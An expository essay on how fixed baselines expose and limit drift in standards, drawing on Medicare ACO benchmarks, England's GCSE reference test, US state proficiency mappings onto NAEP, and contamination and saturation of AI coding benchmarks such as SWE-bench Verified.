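LaPointe (2026) reports in *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* that the program saved Medicare $2.5 billion in 2025, its highest total so far. The 75% adjustment cannot have caused these savings, because it starts in 2027. CMS expects the new rules as a whole to bring in up to a million more patients in an average year and to raise yearly payments to ACOs, net of what they repay, by about $1.1 billion. Medicare will gain only if the additional savings exceed the additional payments.

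CMS is also trying a much longer commitment. Its LEAD model, a separate ACO program, begins in January 2027 and for ten years will not reset benchmarks based on participants' lower spending, according to TechTarget's *REACH ACOs save $2.5B as model prepares for LEAD shift*. An ACO that permanently cuts spending by $600 in the first year can then benefit for the whole decade instead of losing part of the gain at its next renewal. But if the starting benchmark is too generous, Medicare may overpay throughout that period. The incentive in the final years will depend on what ACOs expect after 2036, a difficulty Soviet enterprises also faced at the end of a five-year plan.

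## Fixed reference points that reveal and limit drift

A fixed baseline lets agents keep what they save and can also show how far a standard has moved. Suppose a safety limit loosens by one unit at each yearly review. Each review records a change of one unit, and only a comparison with the original limit shows that the total after ten reviews is ten units. Placebo-based margins in drug trials and pre-AI baselines in risk reports allow this comparison, but a comparison with peers shifts whenever the peers do.

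Measuring the drift doesn't stop it. To limit it, the principal can build the baseline into the reset rule, giving it a weight w and giving the loosened standard the remaining weight, 1 − w. If the standard is D units from the baseline before a review, loosening takes it to D + 1, and averaging then pulls it back:

new drift = (1 − w) × (D + 1)

The drift stops growing when the new drift equals the old:

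D = (1 − w) × (D + 1), so D = (1 − w)/w

A standard that starts at the baseline approaches this limit from below, because each review multiplies the remaining distance by (1 − w). After n reviews:

drift = [(1 − w)/w] × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ]

With w at 0.2, the drift is 0.8 after one review, 1.44 after two and 3.6 after ten, and it never exceeds 4.

| Weight on the baseline | Drift after 5 reviews | Drift after 10 reviews | Limit |
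|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The limit holds only if reviewers do not compensate for the baseline's pull by loosening more. If they loosen by two units each time, the limit doubles to 8. If each review loosens the standard by a percentage of its current level, a baseline with little weight may not limit the drift. With w at 0.2, the standard settles 67% above the baseline if each review loosens it by 10%, but never settles if each loosens it by 25% or more.

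The same formula also limits justified changes. Suppose each one-unit loosening was correct because new evidence kept showing that the original limit was too strict. After ten reviews, the right standard is 10 units from the baseline, but the actual one is only 3.6 units away, which makes it 6.4 units too strict.

### England's exam grades

At 16, most students in England take exams called GCSEs, which are graded from 9 down to 1. Exam boards write new papers every year, so each year they decide how many marks a grade requires. The regulator, Ofqual, has them follow a principle called comparable outcomes. According to Ofqual's *Some thoughts on comparable outcomes* (2016), results should be stable if students' ability and everything else that affects their performance stay the same. The boards normally judge ability from national tests that students took at 11. If this year's students did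 as well at 11 as last year's, the boards expect to award about the same share of each grade. This prevents small acts of generosity by examiners from adding up from year to year.

This method can also hide real progress. Suppose 20% of students earned at least a grade 7 in maths last year, and better teaching in secondary schools would raise that to 24% this year. This year's students had the same results at 11 as last year's, so the boards expect 20% again and raise the number of marks required for a 7. Since 2017, Ofqual has used a separate test, the National Reference Test, to check for such changes.

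*National Reference Test results digest 2026* (Burge and Benson, 2026) describes how the test works. In February and March 2026, 6,757 students at 349 schools took the English test and 6,899 students at 350 schools took the maths test. Each test lasts an hour and is worth 50 marks. Each subject has eight booklets, and every question appears in two of them, so statisticians can place all the students on one scale. Questions also recur from year to year, which puts different years on the same scale.

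The baseline comes from the 2017 GCSE results. That year, 19.9% of students earned at least a grade 7 in maths, so the statisticians found the level of ability that the top 19.9% reached on the reference test. Every year since, they have estimated the share of students who reach that level.

Ofqual's *The National Reference Test* calls the test "no-stakes." Students receive no individual results, so schools have little reason to prepare them for it, but students may not try hard. In 2026, students reported less effort and less preparation than students had in 2017.

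| Year | Maths, grade 7 or above | Maths, grade 4 or above | English, grade 7 or above | English, grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19.9% | 70.7% | 16.8% | 69.9% |
| 2019 | 22.6% | 73.2% | 16.7% | 66.0% |
| 2020 | 24.4% | 74.5% | 18.4% | 68.3% |
| 2022 | 21.2% | 71.6% | 17.2% | 65.8% |
| 2023 | 20.0% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 66.1% |
| 2024 | 22.3% | 70.8% | 16.2% | 65.1% |
| 2025 | 22.2% | 70.8% | 18.3% | 66.9% |
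| 2026 | 23.9% | 71.6% | 17.6% | 66.1% |

The 95% confidence intervals for these estimates mostly extend 1.2 to 1.8 points either side. The share of students at grade 7 or above in maths rose by 1.7 points between 2025 and 2026, which is within the sampling error of about 1.8 points for a difference between two years. The rise since 2017 is 4.0 points, much more than sampling error would explain. Someone who compared each year only with the previous one could have dismissed the latest increase as noise.

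### When the reference test changes grades

Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) reports that the test led the regulator to require exam boards to set lower maths boundaries for grades 5 to 9 than they otherwise would have. Ofqual's *GCSE Level 1 and 2 results 2026 at a glance* (2026) reports that the share of 16-year-olds with at least a grade 7 in maths rose by 0.8 percentage points.

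That is much less than the 4-point rise on the reference test, partly because 2017 was the first year of new GCSE courses. Results typically dip when an exam is new and recover as teachers and students get used to it, which Ofqual calls the sawtooth effect. Because 2017 was a low starting point, some of the later rise may reflect familiarity with the exam. Since 2019, when Ofqual expects the courses had become established, the rise is only 1.3 points.

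Ofqual had already seen significant gains in maths in 2019, 2024 and 2025 but did not adjust grades in those years. It attributed the 2019 gain to the sawtooth effect, and in 2024 and 2025 it wanted more evidence of a lasting trend. The reference test therefore influences grades through Ofqual's judgement, with no set weight like w in the formula.

In English, the estimated share of students reaching grade 4 was 3.8 percentage points lower in 2026 than in 2017. The fall was statistically significant, but Ofqual did not adjust English grades because it judged that there was no "clear and sustained trend". However, the estimate has been below the 2017 figure in every later year, and it has stayed between 65.1% and 66.9% for the last five. Results can stay lower without continuing to fall. The sawtooth effect also makes the fall harder to dismiss, because results should have risen from a low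 starting point in 2017.

Ofqual has some reasons for caution. Its analysis suggests that lower motivation may explain some, but not most, of the fall in English, and it also waited before acting on the gains in maths. But if a regulator responds more readily to improvements than to declines, grades will become easier to get over time, even with a fixed baseline. Ofqual's stated principle is to treat improvements and declines alike, and it plans to re-examine English closely in 2027.

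The reference test became more important in 2025 and 2026, when exam boards had no age-11 test scores for most 16-year-olds because the pandemic had cancelled those tests in 2020 and 2021. The boards instead used a "common centres" approach, comparing results at schools that entered students in both of the years being compared. *The impact of the failure to account for KS2 cohort effects* warns that even the usual predictions can be too harsh on courses that attract high-attaining students and too lenient on others. Such errors do not affect the reference test, because it measures students' performance directly.

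### Pass marks in the American states

The U.S. federal government measured drift in standards that the states set. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to bring all students up to "proficient" by 2014, but let each state write its own tests and define "proficient". A state could therefore get closer to the goal by teaching better or by lowering its pass mark.

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) compares these pass marks using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students in every state. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Buckley, 2011) explains the method with two states. In 2009, 70% of eighth graders in both Arizona and New Hampshire met their state's reading standard. On NAEP's 500-point scale, the top 70% of Arizona's students scored at least 241, while New Hampshire's top 70% scored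 at least 256. New Hampshire's standard was therefore about 15 points stricter.

NCES repeated the exercise every two years. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin, 2009) covered 2005 to 2007, and a 2011 report with the same title (Bandeira de Mello, 2011) extended the comparison to 2009. The table counts states that substantially changed their tests and whose standards then moved by a statistically significant amount.

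| Grade and subject | 2005–2007: lowered / raised | 2007–2009: lowered / raised | 2005–2009: lowered / raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading | 4 / 4 | 1 / 7 | 5 / 7 |
| Grade 8 reading | 7 / 0 | 2 / 6 | 14 / 5 |
| Grade 4 maths | 6 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 7 / 8 |
| Grade 8 maths | 9 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 14 / 5 |
| All cases | 26 / 12 | 5 / 21 | 40 / 25 |

The bottom row counts cases, not states, because one state can appear in all four rows above it. South Carolina, for example, lowered its standard in every grade and subject between 2007 and 2009. Each comparison covers a different set of states, so the last column is not the sum of the other two. The counts are also easy to overstate. An early version of *NCES Finds States Lowered 'Proficiency' Bar* (Viadero, 2009) reported that most states had made their tests less rigorous between 2005 and 2007. According to the correction, this happened in nearly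 half of the cases where a state had changed its tests, which matches 26 cases out of 58.

The approaching deadline gave states a reason to lower their standards, and the figures for 2005 to 2007 fit that explanation. But between 2007 and 2009, when the deadline was closer, most changes raised standards. Mississippi's standard in grade 4 reading, for example, rose from 163 to 210 on the NAEP scale.

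Standards rose much more after most states adopted the Common Core, a shared set of goals for what students should learn. Education Next's *After Common Core, States Set Rigorous Standards* found that 45 states had raised their standards since 2011, with the largest increases between 2013 and 2015. Salisbury Post's *Study* (2016) reported that 36 states raised their standards in those two years and five lowered them. Starting in 2012, the federal government also released many states from the 2014 deadline, which removed one reason to keep standards low.

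Yee and Cramer (2026), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, confirm the change with federal data. In grade 4 reading, only 22 of 48 states had a standard at or above NAEP's "Basic" level in 2013, compared with 47 states in 2019 and 46 in 2022. The gap between the strictest and most lenient states shrank from 76 points in 2013 to 38 in 2019, then widened to 49 in 2022.

FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* lists Oklahoma, New York, Wisconsin and Alaska among the states that have since lowered their standards again. Oklahoma reported that the share of fourth graders proficient in reading rose 24 points between 2022 and 2024, without disclosing that it had lowered the standard. State records later showed that scores would have been flat or slightly down from 2023 under the old standard. Oklahoma's reading results on NAEP fell between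 2022 and 2024.

American standards have therefore moved in both directions since 2005, and the mapping shows when. It is harder to tell whether the mapping has also limited their movement. States do not have to give the NAEP results any weight, so w in their reset rules is formally zero. The publicity may have embarrassed some states into raising their standards, but it coincided with the Common Core and changes in federal policy, which could also explain the increases.

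The mapping can also show a change in a state's standard when there was none. NCES's *2024 preliminary findings* put the grade 4 reading standards of both Oklahoma and Illinois one level lower than in 2022. Oklahoma had lowered its standard, but Illinois did not change its pass marks until 2025. The preliminary figures come from a simplified method, and in the previous round, results for 11 states changed between the preliminary and official versions. Even with the full method, a state's position can shift because of random variation or differences between what its test and NAEP cover.

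### Baselines that are wrong or out of date

An error in a baseline affects every later comparison. If Ofqual did not allow for the sawtooth effect, it could mistake students' growing familiarity with an exam for better maths. NAEP's pass marks have not changed since the early 1990s, and by law they are still used on a trial basis. NCES warns that they are not necessarily more valid than the states' own standards.

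Kansas changed its pass marks in 2025, arguing that the old ones were wrong. According to the state's education department, students often had to score in the top quarter nationally to count as proficient. Some who fell short on the state test scored 22 on the ACT, a college admissions test, which is above the national average. The department said the change was about accuracy and "not lowering expectations". In 2022, the NAEP mapping placed three of Kansas's four standards at the "Proficient" level, which few states reached. That supports the claim that Kansas was unusually strict, but a common scale cannot show how much a proficient student should know.

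A baseline that was right at first can become obsolete. Suppose a third of the questions on a 1970s maths test required long calculations by hand, and schools later taught less of this and more statistics. Scores could fall even if students became better at everything schools now teach. If examiners replaced the questions to match the new curriculum, they could no longer compare the results with those of the 1970s.

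The United States has dealt with this by running two versions of NAEP. The main version follows current teaching, while the long-term trend version keeps many of its original questions and is still taken on paper. NPR's *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (2026) reports that 13-year-olds' average maths score on the long-term version rose by 21 points between 1978 and 2012 but has since fallen most of the way back. Their reading score is not significantly different from the first one, in 1971. However, maintaining two tests costs money and requires continuing political support. NPR reports that there will be no new long-term results for a while, so nobody will be measuring students against the baseline during that time.

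### Tests that have become too familiar

People can also learn what a fixed test covers. Buckley reports that the share of Idaho students who met one of the state's reading standards rose from 86.1% in 2007 to 91.6% in 2009, while the share who reached the equivalent level on NAEP fell to 84.4%. In grade 4 reading, 22 of 40 states reported more progress on their own tests than their students made on NAEP over those two years, and four reported less. Teachers may have concentrated on what the state tests covered. Their students may have learned that material, but the gains did not extend to reading in general.

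AI models can learn a test more directly, because developers train them on vast amounts of public text and code. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, consists of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. The problems and their fixes are public, so they can end up in training data.

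In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. To look for signs that models had already seen the answers, OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Google's model did so when given little more than a problem's identification number.

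Such knowledge was especially useful because many of the hidden tests were faulty. One task required a new setting with a particular name that the problem description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a later release of the software that introduced this setting. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

The faulty tests also limited the useful range of the benchmark. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. If none of these were solvable without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the slowdown near the top did little to show whether their abilities were still improving.

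METR's tests of how long a task AI models can complete have also reached the limit of what they can measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. If one model's true horizon were 20 hours and its successor's were 60, these tasks could not reliably show the difference.

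OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were also broken. A new test therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it, and switching to it does not by itself show how its scores relate to scores on the old test.

### Replacing a test without losing the scale

Examiners can make that connection by using the old and new tests together for a time. Suppose a group of students takes both and averages 60 marks on the old test and 45 on the new one. The new test is then 15 marks harder. If the next year's students take only the new test and average 48, their result is equivalent to 63 on the old one, an improvement of 3. Without the overlap, a drop from 60 to 48 would look like a serious decline. (If the difference in difficulty varies between weak and strong students,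 examiners have to match the two tests at several levels.)

The tests can also share some questions, so that nobody has to take both. If this year's test repeats 20 questions from last year's, and both years' students get 70% of them right, the two groups are probably equally able. Any difference in their scores on the remaining questions then reflects how hard those questions are. NCES kept NAEP's reading scores comparable when it introduced a new framework for the test in 2009.

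Shared questions are useful only if their difficulty stays the same. In 2026, the analysts of England's reference test noticed that students' performance on two English questions had changed relative to the other questions. Markers had applied a different standard to one, and recent news may have influenced students' answers to the other. The analysts stopped using either question to link the years.

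A long series of overlaps can itself drift, because each link adds some error. If each link has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the total error after ten links has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If each link errs by 0.3 points in the same direction, the total error after ten links is 3 points. The analysts of the reference test reduce this risk by analysing all ten years together and re-estimating the earlier results each time, instead of linking each year only to the one before.

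Sometimes the old and new exams share no questions. When England awarded grades for new GCSE courses in French, German and Spanish in 2026, Ofqual promised that the first students to take them would be neither advantaged nor disadvantaged. The comparable outcomes approach keeps that promise by assuming that this year's students are as able as earlier ones. This is fair to the students, but because of that assumption, the grades cannot show whether the new courses taught them more.

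If only the pass mark changes, an overlap takes almost no extra work, because officials can apply the new mark to old results. Chalkbeat's *Illinois standardized test scores show growth with new benchmarks* (2025) reports that after Illinois changed its pass marks, Chicago's school district applied the new ones to results from the previous three years. Parents could then see how much of the apparent improvement came from the new marks.

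For AI benchmarks, evaluators have to start running the old and new tests together before models reach the top of the old one. Suppose three models score 50, 65 and 80 out of 100 on the old test and 20, 35 and 50 on the new one. The new test is 30 points harder, so a later model's score of 80 on it is equivalent to 110 on the old scale, beyond what the old test could measure. If evaluators wait until every model scores close to 100 on the old test, they cannot work out this relationship. If the models had seen the old answers and scored 10 points too high as a result, evaluators would think the new test was 10 points harder than it is and would overestimate every later model on the old scale.

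Unlike examiners, evaluators can run an old model on a new test years later, if its developer has kept it available. They can also check whether the way they run a test has affected the scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the research organisation significantly upgraded its scaffold for this benchmark in February 2026. The scaffold is the software through which a model works on the problems. Running the same models with the old and new scaffolds would show how much of any later increase in scores came from the upgrade.
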